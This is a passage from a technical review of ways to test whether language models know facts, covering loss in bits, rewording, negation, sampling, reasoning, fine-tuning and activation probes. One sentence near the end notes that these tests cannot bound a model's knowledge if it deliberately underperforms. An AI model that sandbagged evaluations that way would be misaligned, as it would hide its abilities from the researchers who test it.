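The result shows that a model can keep each individual fact while it gains and loses the ability to combine them, so low loss on two facts is weak evidence that the model can answer a question that needs both. It doesn't show that large models lose this ability as they train, because the models tested are very small, the sentences all follow one template, and no developer uses the design that showed the decline. Large models can combine some facts, as the experiments of Yang and colleagues on country questions showed.

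### Whether small models, adapters or invented data explain the results

A sceptic could attribute these failures to shortcuts in the experiments, since the models are often small, some of the training uses adapters, and much of the text is artificial. Each objection applies to some of the experiments.

Increasing a model's size reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The results of Allen-Zhu and Li held in later work with 1 billion parameters and 20 million invented people. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters did better than the 7-billion version at every stage, but after training on the new articles and then on questions, it answered only 46.4 per cent of questions correctly, against 78.2 per cent with the article supplied. The gap was smaller than the 7-billion model's, and a much larger model might narrow it further. None of these experiments trained one of today's leading models on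 new documents.

The use of adapters is a serious weakness only in the study by Mousavi and colleagues. Allen-Zhu and Li trained all the parameters of their models in pretraining, and fine-tuning failed with or without adapters. The OLMo experiment continued the original pretraining and showed the same forgetting and the same advantage for varied wording.

The objection about artificial text is more convincing. When each person has exactly one biography, with the facts always in the same order, a model can easily attach facts to the wrong cues. Allen-Zhu and Li partly answered this by having Llama write more natural biographies, and models trained on one of these per person still reached an accuracy of only about 10 per cent. Jiang and colleagues used real articles. But as with the invented capitals, the objection is stronger for well-known facts, because pretraining text already states them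 in many ways.

Earlier pretraining helps even with artificial text. Jiang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on invented biographies from Allen-Zhu and Li, and it answered 29.6 per cent of the questions correctly. Also training it on questions and articles about other subjects raised this to 58.1 per cent. The training differed too much for an exact comparison with the 9.7 per cent scored by models trained from scratch, but the improvement is consistent with the celebrity result. A model that has already been trained on varied text about many people is better at attaching a new fact to the right name.

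Near-total failure therefore seems limited to small models trained on a narrow range of text. Partial failure is much more widespread, and a developer who trains a pretrained model on a new document can expect it. Llama 2 correctly answered 95.2 per cent of the questions about the same invented people when their biographies were in the prompt.

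## What low loss and high loss do show

After training on articles about new films, Llama 2 failed most questions about them but could predict almost every token of the articles. The articles contain many names and dates that nobody could work out from the rest of the page, so training must have stored some information about them in the model's parameters. We can measure the strength of this evidence in bits.

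### How many bits a fact takes

One bit is the information in a toss of a fair coin. A loss in bits uses the base-2 logarithm, so a token with a probability of 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit and a token with a probability of 1/4 has a loss of 2 bits.

In Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies, each person's birth city is chosen at random from 200. The baseline loss for a model that has learned nothing about the person is therefore log₂ 200, or 7.64 bits. If a trained model gives the right city a probability of 0.8, its loss is 0.32 bits, which is 7.32 bits below the baseline. The text before the city cannot explain this difference, so it came from the model's parameters or from luck.

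A model that has never seen the facts has a probability of at most 2⁻ᵏ of saving k bits or more by luck. For a single person this bound is weak, because a model that always answers "Boston" will be right for one person in 200. But the probability of saving 7.32 bits on each of ten people by luck is at most 2⁻⁷³.

The argument holds only if the context doesn't help anyone guess the fact, the text hasn't already stated it, and the loss covers the fact token alone. If half of all the people were born in New York, a model that had learned only this would have a loss of 1 bit for each New Yorker, so a loss of 0.32 bits would be just 0.68 bits lower. If the text had already named the city, even a model that didn't know the fact could have a loss near zero. And if the city were one of 50 tokens, the reduction of 7.32 bits would lower the average by only 0.15 bits per token, which a slightly better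 grasp of grammar could also do.

A model can also guess a fact from other facts it has stored. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) gives the example of Mary, who grew up in France, went to French schools and writes books in French. A model can infer that Mary's native language is French even if no text stated it. Low loss on "French" would then show that the model has stored something about Mary, but not that it learned her native language from a text.

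The models of Zucchet and colleagues reached such a baseline before they learned anything about individuals, and reaching it greatly reduces loss. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, an untrained model has a loss of about 15.6 bits on the city, so a loss of 7.64 bits is already more than halfway to zero. Behnia and colleagues found the same order in their small models, which first narrowed their predictions to the tokens that could be answers and only later learned which answer was right.

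Allen-Zhu and Li apply the same accounting to whole models. They add up the loss on only the tokens that state facts and compare it with the number of bits needed to write the facts down. The five independent attributes in each biography take about 47 bits to write down. GPT-2-style models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

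They report 2 bits per parameter for every kind of data they used, including one where each person has a single biography with its sentences in a fixed random order. In their earlier experiments, models trained on biographies like these answered only 4.4 per cent of questions about people left out of the fine-tuning. The models had stored the information in their parameters but could not use it to answer questions.

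Ordinary text doesn't come with a list of equally likely answers. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, therefore use a second model as the baseline. If the tested model gives a text the probability p and the second model gives it the probability r, then

memorised bits = max(0, log₂(p / r))

With p = 0.8 and r = 1/200, the formula again gives 7.32 bits. If a text states the value of 2¹⁰⁰ and both models can do the arithmetic, the result is close to zero, as it should be. It is hard to find a second model that guesses well but hasn't learned the fact. In their tests on real text, Morris and colleagues used a larger model whose training data included all of the smaller model's. The larger model may have learned many of the same facts, in which case the formula gives too few bits.

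### Loss as a predictor of benchmark scores

Developers also trust loss because it has tracked benchmark scores closely. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same English and Chinese text and tested them at regular intervals on 12 tasks. On TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge, the correlation between loss and score was −0.994, almost a perfect straight line, with scores rising as loss fell. Models of different sizes with the same loss had about the same score. On MMLU, which uses multiple-choice exam questions, every model scored no better than chance until its loss fell to about 2.2 nats, and then began to improve.

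In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found nearly the same result for 31 public models from different developers. Loss on recent web pages, measured in bits per character, had a correlation of −0.951 with TriviaQA scores. The correlation with knowledge scores depended on the kind of text, and was much weaker when they measured loss on computer code.

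Later tests have been less favourable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that in most cases task scores did not follow a predictable curve, even with the same training and test text. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) found that the relation between training loss and loss on tasks depends mainly on the training data and hardly at all on the model's design. Du and colleagues kept the data fixed, which may be why they got such a tight fit.

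But models trained on identical data can still differ in the facts they recall. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained four types of model on the same Wikipedia text and gave them a cloze test of facts. The results for their larger versions, with roughly 400 million parameters each, were:

| Model type | Facts right (%) | Perplexity on mixed text | Perplexity on last words of story passages |
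|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 30.4 | 17,984 | 593 |
| LLaMA | 34.4 | 216,732 | 508 |
| xLSTM | 30.7 | 890 | 739 |
| Mamba2 | 32.1 | 1,117 | 1,594 |

The perplexities are very high because the models were trained only on Wikipedia. LLaMA got the most facts right and had the lowest perplexity on the stories, but by far the highest on the mixed text. The ranking of these models by loss therefore depends on which text is used.

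*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that average loss alone isn't enough to predict scores on every task. To try to improve the forecasts, its method replaces average loss with the probabilities of individual tokens, and uses these and a model's earlier scores to predict its future scores.

### From many models to one fact

A correlation between loss and test scores across models is weak evidence about whether a model knows a particular fact. If a model's loss correctly predicts a score of 60 per cent on TriviaQA, the model still gets 40 per cent of the questions wrong, and the average doesn't show which ones. Two models with the same loss and score could also know different facts.

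*Beyond Scaling* gives a rough idea of how much less accurate predictions of recall are for single facts than for groups of facts. It predicts recall from the model's size and from how often the two names in a fact appear in the training data, separately and together. For Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, its predictions explained 86 per cent of the variation in accuracy between groups of similar facts. For individual facts, the typical error was about 27 percentage points. This method doesn't use loss, but a forecast based on average loss uses even less information about the particular fact.

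Models also learn and forget individual facts during training. *LMEnt* (2025) tested a 1-billion-parameter model on factual questions every 20,000 steps. Between tests, the model forgot some facts involving names that had appeared together more than 1,000 times, and learned others involving names that had appeared together ten times or fewer.

### What minimising the loss guarantees

Cao and Vempala's bound on distinguishers, given earlier, applies to any model with low excess loss. Their main theorem is about what training produces. The procedure finds the network with the lowest loss at a chosen size, then the one with the lowest loss at a slightly larger size. If the larger network lowers the loss by less than ε²/4k, the procedure keeps the smaller one. With a probability of at least 0.9, two sizes are enough, and no distinguisher of limited size that reads k tokens will then have an advantage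 of more than ε.

The proof turns any successful check into a better model. If a check for wrong birthplaces has advantage *a*, lowering the probability of continuations that fail it reduces the loss by at least *a*²/4*k* per token. A slightly larger network has room for both the old model and the check. So if the larger network's loss is no lower, there can't have been a useful check.

This guarantee supports trusting low loss for patterns that occur all the time, but not for one rare fact. A program that checks birthplaces has to contain them, so the network must grow with the number of facts. The advantage is an average over all positions in the text, so if a person's birthplace comes up once in a million positions, a model that always gets it wrong gives the check an advantage of at most one in a million. The theorem is also about recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer,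 and it assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss.

### Models with equal loss and unequal ability

Even models that reach the minimum possible loss can differ in how well they do other tasks. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained fill-in-the-blank models on artificial text with known probabilities, so they could tell when a model's loss had reached the minimum. Among models with almost the same loss, larger ones did better on classification tasks, and a model kept improving on these tasks after its loss had stopped falling. The researchers could also make a model worse at the tasks without raising its loss, by adding a training objective designed to do so. Models at the minimum loss all make the same predictions, so the differences must lie in how they represent the text internally.

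In *Nexus*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in ordinary pretraining. Their method favours parameter changes that reduce the loss on several kinds of text at once. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way had nearly the same pretraining loss as one trained normally, but its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, was 15 per cent higher. Its loss on text from other sources was 0.012 lower, so testing on that text would have revealed a small part of the difference.

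A model with lower loss sometimes does worse on tasks. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares a network of 64 wide layers with one of 256 narrow layers, both trained on the same 250 billion tokens. The wide network had clearly lower training loss but slightly lower task scores. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models that differed only in weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small during training. Models with lower loss usually did better on later tasks, but in some groups they did worse.

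Most of these tasks test reasoning, coding or classification, so they don't show that two models with equal loss on the fact tokens would recall different numbers of facts. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with biographies are more relevant, because models stored the same number of bits per parameter from two kinds of text but could answer questions about only one of them.

### High loss on a fact that is still there

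According to premise 4, high loss means the knowledge is absent. The information argument doesn't support this. A model needs stored information to predict an unguessable fact, but it can have the information and still give the right token a low probability.

The simplest reason a model can have high loss on a fact it knows is that a sentence can have several good continuations. *Beyond Scaling* gives "Europe" as the answer to "Paris is located in", but only 4.3 per cent of the responses contained that word. A model that puts most of its probability on "France" has little left for "Europe", so its loss on "Europe" is high even if it knows which continent Paris is in.

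A model's loss also depends on the format of the text it was trained to predict. Huang and colleagues left out models fine-tuned for conversation, because such models learn to predict answers to requests and no longer predict arbitrary text as well. A chatbot may therefore have higher loss on an encyclopedia than the model it came from, even if fine-tuning removed no facts.

Poor calibration can also raise the loss. Suppose a model gives the right city a probability of 0.05 and splits the rest equally among the other 199. Its loss is 4.3 bits, which suggests ignorance when compared with 0.32 bits. But the right city is about ten times as likely as any other, so if the model always gives its most probable answer, it will be right every time. Comparing the loss with the baseline of 7.64 bits would show that the model favors the right city.

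Training a model on new facts can make it worse at recalling earlier ones. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B, an open model, 20 invented facts one after another. One was that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. When they taught each fact by repeating a single statement, the model correctly answered only 1 per cent of questions about the first 19 facts after training on the 20th. When they used 24 varied examples per fact, it answered 46 per cent correctly.

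They then looked at 54 cases in which the model had learned a fact from repeated statements but now failed every question about it. Training had raised the log-probability of a statement of the fact, and in the median case 69 per cent of that gain remained. In more than two thirds of the wrong answers, the model gave content from a fact it had learned later. In a separate experiment, using varied examples for the later facts raised accuracy on an earlier one by 38 percentage points, while how the model had learned the earlier fact made no clear difference.

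The statements were still more probable than before training, but the model couldn't answer the questions, so lower loss on a statement doesn't guarantee that a model can answer questions about it. The model's failure to answer also didn't mean that training on later facts had erased every trace of the earlier ones. O'Neill and colleagues are cautious about this second point, since they tracked only one statement per fact and did not show that the model could still be made to give the answers. The model also got worse at general tests, so some of the failures may have little to do with these facts.

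Loss can rise because certain words become less likely in every context. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, trained English-language and multilingual models on Korean text and measured how much their loss on English and code rose. For one OLMo model, it rose by 1.1 nats per token. At every position, training lowers the probability of all tokens except the correct one. An English word that never appears in the Korean text is never the correct one, so training keeps lowering its probability. Each reduction is tiny, but the usual training algorithm enlarges small steps that always go in the same direction.

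When Han and colleagues froze the output parameters of such rarely used tokens during training, 31 to 51 per cent of the increase in loss disappeared in five of their six settings, and the models learned Korean just as well. So a good part of the higher loss came from how the models produce words. The researchers measured loss and did not test facts, so this doesn't prove that the facts survived. Editing the same parameters after training removed less than 5 per cent of the increase, because by then the parameters also held adjustments that partly made up for the damage, and the edit disrupted those too.

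### Training text, new wording and questions

Low loss on a fact in a model's training text shows that the model can reproduce the fact in that text, but the model may be relying on the exact wording. Low loss on an unseen rewording rules this out, though the model may still have learned only that two names go together, as with Andoria and Copperton. A question in new words is a stricter test because it leaves out most of the cues in the original passage.

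The table lists what low loss and high loss show for a fact that meets the conditions of the information argument. "Low" means that the total loss over the answer's tokens is less than 1 bit, so the model gives the answer a probability above one half.

| Low loss on | Encoding | Recall | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fact in its training text | Sufficient | Not sufficient | Not sufficient |
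| The answer to one question in new words | Sufficient | Sufficient | Not sufficient |
| The answers to questions in several wordings and both directions | Sufficient | Sufficient | Sufficient |

In any of these cases, a model can know a fact without having low loss on it, because it may give the right answer in other words, as with "Robert Paterson", or only after some reasoning. But ignorance becomes a more likely explanation as a researcher tries more wordings and formats without finding a loss below the baseline.

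Loss can detect weaker traces of a fact than a researcher would find by asking questions and grading the answers. If a model gives the right city a probability of 0.05, its randomly sampled answers will usually name another city, and a handful of samples would probably miss the fact. The loss immediately shows that the right city is ten times as likely as it would be by chance.

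## Rewording the question and eliciting the answer

Researchers can question a model even when they can't see its token probabilities, and questions test recall directly. But the result depends on how the researcher asks. A model may fail because the question was badly worded (a false negative), or succeed through luck or unintended help from the researcher (a false positive). Most ways of reducing one error increase the other.

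### Filling in blanks

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) say a model knows that Dante was born in Florence if it completes "Dante was born in __" with "Florence". They built LAMA, the set of questions that Poerner and colleagues later filtered to remove easy guesses. For each kind of fact, such as birthplace, they wrote one sentence template and filled in up to a thousand subjects. Every answer is a single token. The model ranks about 21,000 candidate words for the blank, and its answer is correct only if it ranks the right word first.

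Because LAMA uses ranks, its results can differ from what the loss suggests. BERT-large completed "Hamburg Airport is named after" with "Hess", at a log-probability of −7.0. "Hamburg", the answer LAMA counts as correct, came fourth at −7.5. If "Hamburg" had scored just above −7.0, the model would have counted as knowing the fact despite a loss of about 7 nats.

On the main part of LAMA, BERT-large got 32.3 per cent of the facts right, while always giving the most common answer for each kind of fact would score 22.0 per cent. Some of its wrong answers differed from the answer key only in spelling or in being plural. It put the politician Gordon Scholes in the "Labour" party where the key had "Labor", and it called the English bulldog a subclass of "dogs" instead of "dog". Some blanks also have several correct answers. *Common Sense Beyond English* (2021) gives the example "birds have", which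 can be completed with either "legs" or "eyes".

Petroni and colleagues called their scores a lower bound on what a model knows, since a different sentence might have drawn out more facts. To find better sentences, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, searched Wikipedia for sentences that mention both halves of a known fact and turned the words connecting them into new prompts. They also reworded existing prompts by translating them into German and back. They chose among the prompts using facts that were not in LAMA. These are the best results for each approach, in per cent of facts:

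| Prompts | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| One written by hand | 31.1 | 32.3 |
| The best single prompt for each kind of fact | 34.1 | 39.4 |
| A weighted combination | 39.6 | 43.9 |
| Correct with any of the prompts | 52.6 | 56.1 |

Replacing "plays in" with "plays at" in a prompt about athletes' positions raised BERT's accuracy by 23.2 percentage points. A fact that BERT misses with one prompt may therefore still be in its parameters. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) likewise found that models hold more facts than the best single prompt reveals.

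But not all of the improvement reflects extra knowledge. Jiang and colleagues also calculated accuracy separately for each answer and averaged the results, so that common answers counted no more than rare ones. By this measure, the weighted combination raised BERT-base's accuracy only from 22.8 to 26.6 per cent. Much of the original gain must have come from facts with common answers, which are the easiest to guess. And for a person's religion, one of the most successful prompts was "who converted to", which is about changing religion, a different fact from having one.

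### Agreement across wordings

Instead of looking for the best wording, researchers can check whether a model gives the same answer to all of them. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, built ParaRel for this purpose. It has 328 sentence patterns for 38 kinds of fact, for example "premiered on" and "originally aired on" for a television series and its network. For each fact, they compare the model's answers to every pair of wordings:

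consistency = pairs with the same answer / all pairs

Eight wordings of a question make 28 pairs. If seven wordings produce the same answer and one produces a different answer, 21 pairs agree, so the consistency (the share of pairs that agree) is 75 per cent. This score makes sense only for facts with a single right answer, so *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) leaves out facts with more than one. For example, Greece borders both Albania and Bulgaria, so a model that answers Albania to one wording and Bulgaria to another has not contradicted itself.

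BERT-large had the highest consistency of the models tested, at 61.1 per cent, even though it could choose only from words that correctly answered some question of the same kind. It correctly answered LAMA's original wording for 48.1 per cent of facts, at least one wording for 65.7 per cent, and every wording for 29.5 per cent. For example, it correctly completed "Adriaan Pauw was born in" with "Amsterdam", but completed "Adriaan Pauw is native to" with "Madagascar".

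Consistency alone is not evidence of knowledge. A program that always gives the most common answer is perfectly consistent but right only 23.1 per cent of the time. When Elazar and colleagues trained BERT-base to give matching answers alongside its usual task of predicting missing words, consistency rose from 58.2 to 64.0 per cent and accuracy also improved slightly. When they dropped the usual task, consistency rose to 80.8 per cent, but accuracy fell from 45.6 to 16.9 per cent. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) deals with this by scoring agreement and correctness together. It compares a model's answer to a short question with what it writes about the same fact in a longer response. A fact scores +1 if both are right, −1 if both are wrong, and 0 if only one is right.

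Newer models still change their answers. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on reworded questions. They had each model give its most probable response, so that random sampling could not cause any differences. Human annotators agreed that 92 to 98 per cent of the rewordings they checked asked exactly the same thing as the original. Here are some results on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, in per cent:

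| Model | Right on the original wording | Average over all wordings | Grade on the original differs from the usual grade | Grade varies between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3 | 37.4 | 13.9 | 29.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.7 | 15.2 | 6.9 | 18.0 |
| GPT-4o | 19.8 | 17.4 | 19.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 4.2 | 4.0 | 15.0 | 35.5 |

Rewording hardly changed GPT-4.1's average score, because the model got about as many facts newly wrong as newly right. The same could be true on WikiProfile, where Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of rewording on average recall. A stable average over a thousand questions doesn't mean that rewording leaves the answer to any particular question unchanged.

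The last column somewhat exaggerates the problem. Answers were graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so a model that answers one wording wrongly and declines to answer another also counts as varying. This probably explains much of the variation for Qwen 3 32B, which was right only 4 per cent of the time. Larger Qwen 3 models were more consistent, as were models that reasoned before answering, but their grades still varied with the wording.

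### Negation and misleading context

A model that has learned a fact should not affirm its opposite. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) inserted "not" into LAMA's sentences and compared the answers. BERT-large completed both "Birds can __" and "Birds cannot __" with "fly". For facts with a single right answer for each subject, such as birthplaces, BERT-large's top word was the same with and without "not" 45 per cent of the time. For ELMo, an older model, the figure was as high as 89 per cent.

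They also tried to mislead BERT-large by putting a wrong word in front of sentences that it had completed correctly. After "Kiev?", it changed its answer for Anatoly Alexine's birthplace from Moscow to Kiev. A random word made it lose 22 per cent of its correct answers on the same group of facts. A wrong answer to which it had already given a fairly high probability made it lose 60 per cent, and 41 per cent even when twenty neutral sentences separated that word from the sentence to be completed.

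The results don't fully support Kassner and Schütze's conclusion that the models mostly matched patterns and did not recall facts. BERT-large had answered all of these questions correctly before the misleading word was added, so the experiment measured how easily context can override an answer. A stored fact can be easy to override.

Negation is still difficult for recent models. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them on questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", counting only cases where the model had answered the ordinary question correctly. On average, the models repeated the original answer 37 to 71 per cent of the time. On the two sets of factual questions, GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 45 and 56 per cent of cases, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 34 and 49 per cent.

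Models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it. Yoon and colleagues looked inside four open models to explain this. They found that the word "not" weakens the parts of the model that retrieve "Madrid" and strengthens a favourite alternative such as "Paris". If the model has very strong support for "Madrid", the weakening isn't enough to change the answer. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) similarly found components in open models that process negation correctly, and components in later layers that override them with simple shortcuts. Switching off the later components greatly improved the models' answers.

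A model may therefore fail a negation test because it knows the fact too well, which limits what such tests can show about any single fact. They are more informative for comparing the effects of different training texts. For example, Zhang and colleagues taught the same model about Andoria's capital from two kinds of text and found that it distinguished "is" from "is not" after only one of them.

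### Worked examples and repeated sampling

Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do. The easiest way is to put a few solved examples before the question. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) does this with LAMA's own sentence patterns, and *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) reports that such examples improved scores significantly. The examples remove false negatives that occur when a model misinterprets the task. For example, after "Dante was born in Florence", a model is more likely to complete the next sentence about a birthplace with a city than with a country or a year.

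The examples can also show which answers are common. If three out of four example athletes play soccer, then soccer is a reasonable guess for the fifth, even if the model has learned nothing about that athlete. Researchers can check for this by testing on facts whose answers don't appear in the examples.

Repeated sampling finds facts to which a model gives a low probability. If a model gives the right answer with probability p each time, the chance that at least one of k answers is right is

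pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The model in the earlier case, which gives the right city a probability of 0.05, has a 34 per cent chance of producing it at least once in 8 samples and a 99 per cent chance in 100. But a model that knows nothing and guesses at random among 200 cities still has a 39 per cent chance of being right at least once in 100 tries. If there are only ten plausible answers, it is almost certain to succeed. A high pass@100 is therefore good evidence only if the answer is hard to guess. It is safer to count how often the right answer comes up and compare this with how often a guess would be right. Requiring a majority of correct answers, as Calderon and colleagues do, excludes most lucky guesses but misses the weakly stored facts that repeated sampling is meant to find.

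### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning helps even with simple facts, as the gains on WikiProfile showed. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why. They used three models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, and collected up to 100 answers per question. Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both sets of questions, and nearly doubled it for Qwen3-32B on one set when k was large. Questions labelled as needing several steps did not benefit more than simple ones, although there were too few multi-step questions for a precise comparison.

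Part of the gain from reasoning came from extra computation. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on a single try rose from 20.6 per cent without reasoning to 26.2 per cent on one set of questions, and from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent on the other. Writing the sentence once helped less, so the gain did not come only from switching to reasoning mode. Adding more filler raised accuracy up to a point (about 2,000 tokens on the harder questions) and then lowered it.

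Real reasoning helped more than filler because the model recalled related facts. Gekhman and colleagues extracted these facts, removed any that gave the answer away, and put the rest before the question, with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the improvement in pass@k.

Reasoning removes false negatives caused by failed retrieval, but it can add false positives, because a model may infer a fact it never stored. The filler experiment is the best evidence against inference as the explanation, since "Let me think." contains no premises to reason from. The related facts are more ambiguous. Recalling that a footballer spent an entire career in Porto could help a model retrieve a stored birthplace, or it could just make "Porto" a better guess. Removing statements of the answer doesn't separate these possibilities. A stricter test would use facts unrelated to anything else about the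 subject, like the randomly assigned birthplaces in invented biographies.

Reasoning can also mislead a model. When Gemini's reasoning contained invented facts, its final answer was substantially more likely to be wrong.

### Fine-tuning that teaches and fine-tuning that reveals

Fine-tuning on some questions and testing on others can reveal facts that prompts miss. Kazemi, Mittal and Ramachandran (2023) confirm in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction from Language Models* that training on one set of facts improves answers about a different set, though beyond a certain point the side effects can outweigh the benefit. The training teaches the model what kind of answer to give, but it risks teaching the answers too.

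Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, showed that keeping the training facts separate from the test facts does not stop the training facts from helping to predict the test answers. Sets of facts contain patterns, even though learning that Dante was born in Florence should reveal nothing about where John Donne was born. They trained a very simple classifier, with no pretraining on text, on a separate set of facts and tested it on LAMA. It got 24.6 per cent right because it had learned which answers are common and which words in a name go with which answers. For example, an organisation with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA.

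The same patterns can enter a model through a trained prompt. Zhong and colleagues used training to find the best prompt, without changing the model. Their prompts are lists of numbers that take the place of words in the model's input. BERT's score on LAMA rose from 31.1 per cent with handwritten prompts to 48.6 per cent with trained ones. To find out how much of this could have come from the facts used to train the prompts, they repeated the procedure on copies of BERT in which they had replaced some or all of the parameters with random numbers. Such a model knows no facts, but trained prompts still drew some correct answers from it.

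Subtracting this control score from BERT's score would be the wrong way to measure what BERT knows, because it may know many of the facts that the control model predicts correctly. Zhong and colleagues instead separated the facts that a control could predict from those it could not. Their prompts beat earlier ones on both groups. The improvement on facts the controls could not predict is better evidence that training the prompts revealed what BERT knew, although BERT might also exploit patterns that the controls missed.

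Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, separated training and test questions more strictly. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on questions about countries, sports and occupations, using only those with the answer "USA", "soccer" or "actor", and tested it only on questions with other answers. Learning which answers were common in training could only hurt the model on this test.

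They compared two training sets with the same answers, one about well-known subjects, such as Chrysler, and the other about obscure ones. The model's accuracy was 20.1 per cent with prompting alone, 44.5 per cent after training on well-known subjects, and 37.4 per cent after training on obscure ones. Both kinds of fine-tuning therefore revealed facts that prompting had missed. But after training on obscure subjects, the model failed on many questions that it could answer after training on well-known ones. The difference between the two kinds of training was larger for less popular test subjects, so it did not come from a match between the training and test questions.

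Ghosal and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified transformer of one layer. To answer "What is Edwin Wallock's occupation?", the model can rely on the name or on the word "occupation". The name leads to the stored fact, while "occupation" leads only to a plausible guess like "actor". Let S be how strongly the model has stored the link between the name and the right answer. The model answers wrongly when

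attention to the name ≤ d / S

where d is a constant. If the model has stored a training fact only weakly, paying attention to "occupation" lowers the loss more than paying attention to the name. Training then shifts attention away from names in all questions of that type. Strongly stored facts survive this shift, but weak ones no longer reach the output, even though the stored links themselves haven't changed. In the larger Llama model, training on obscure subjects also reduced attention to names.

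Fine-tuning on more questions can make elicitation worse. For a set of multiple-choice history questions, Ghosal and colleagues used the model's loss before fine-tuning to estimate how familiar it was with each fact. Training on the more familiar half gave an accuracy of 61.4 per cent, compared with 55.6 for the less familiar half and 58.8 for all the questions. Loss was a useful guide here to how firmly the model had stored groups of facts. A model's failure after fine-tuning therefore doesn't prove that it lacks a fact, since the fine-tuning may have suppressed it. Tests that retrain a model after unlearning also have to distinguish between teaching it a fact and revealing one it still had.

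### How many wordings are enough

The number of wordings a researcher needs to test depends on the claim. A model that would answer correctly on half of all possible wordings of a question still has a one-in-sixteen chance of passing four randomly chosen ones. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a model would answer correctly on at least nine wordings in ten, a researcher would need 29 correct answers from 29 randomly chosen wordings, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05.

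Showing that a fact is absent is harder. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded if one prompt succeeds, but that prompt may be hard to find. If one wording in a hundred works, a researcher would have to try 299 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one that does, assuming the wordings are independent. Real rewordings resemble one another, so more of them are necessary, and it is better to use very different ones. Jiang and colleagues found that prompts that differed more from each other also tended to differ more in which facts they elicited, although the relation was weak.

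Researchers disagree about what an inconsistent answer means. If a model's right answer turns wrong when the question is reworded, *Hallucination-R1* (2026) treats the change as a sign that the model may have the fact but cannot produce it reliably. Faghih and colleagues also call a fact latent knowledge if the model gets it right in at least one wording. This interpretation is reasonable for answers that are hard to guess, like Bobby Paterson's name, but a model that answers "Glasgow" in two wordings out of ten may be guessing among Scottish cities.

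In Elazar and colleagues' experiment, BERT-large gave matching answers to 65.2 per cent of pairs of rewordings for facts that it got right at least once, and to 48.1 per cent for the rest. Inconsistency is thus more common when a model doesn't know a fact, but the difference is too small to determine whether it knows any particular fact.

Faghih and colleagues also had models reword each question themselves before answering. This increased the share of correct answers for six of seven models, which suggests that the original wording caused some of the failures. But GPT-3.5's correct answers rose only from 9.2 to 12.3 per cent, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5 to 68.2 per cent, because it declined far fewer questions. It apparently couldn't answer most of the questions it had been declining.

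None of these methods can set an upper limit on what a model knows if the model deliberately underperforms. Even if it doesn't, repeated failure can show at most that a fact is hard to reach with the prompts and training that the researchers tried.

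## Probing internal activations, and how the kinds of test compare

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, which is a loss of 4.4 nats on the correct answer. Judged by its loss or its answers, the model doesn't know who makes the bus. But it could still hold information about the bus that doesn't appear in its answers, and researchers use probes to look for such information.

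### How to build a probe

Each layer of a language model turns every token into a list of numbers, called activations. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each list contains 4,096 numbers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) uses the list at the last token of a statement, because by then the model can combine information from the whole statement.

They run the model on 1,116 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them false, and record the activations at one layer. Then they train a classifier to tell the true statements from the false ones. Write h for the activations of a statement and μ for their average over the training statements. The probe is

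p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

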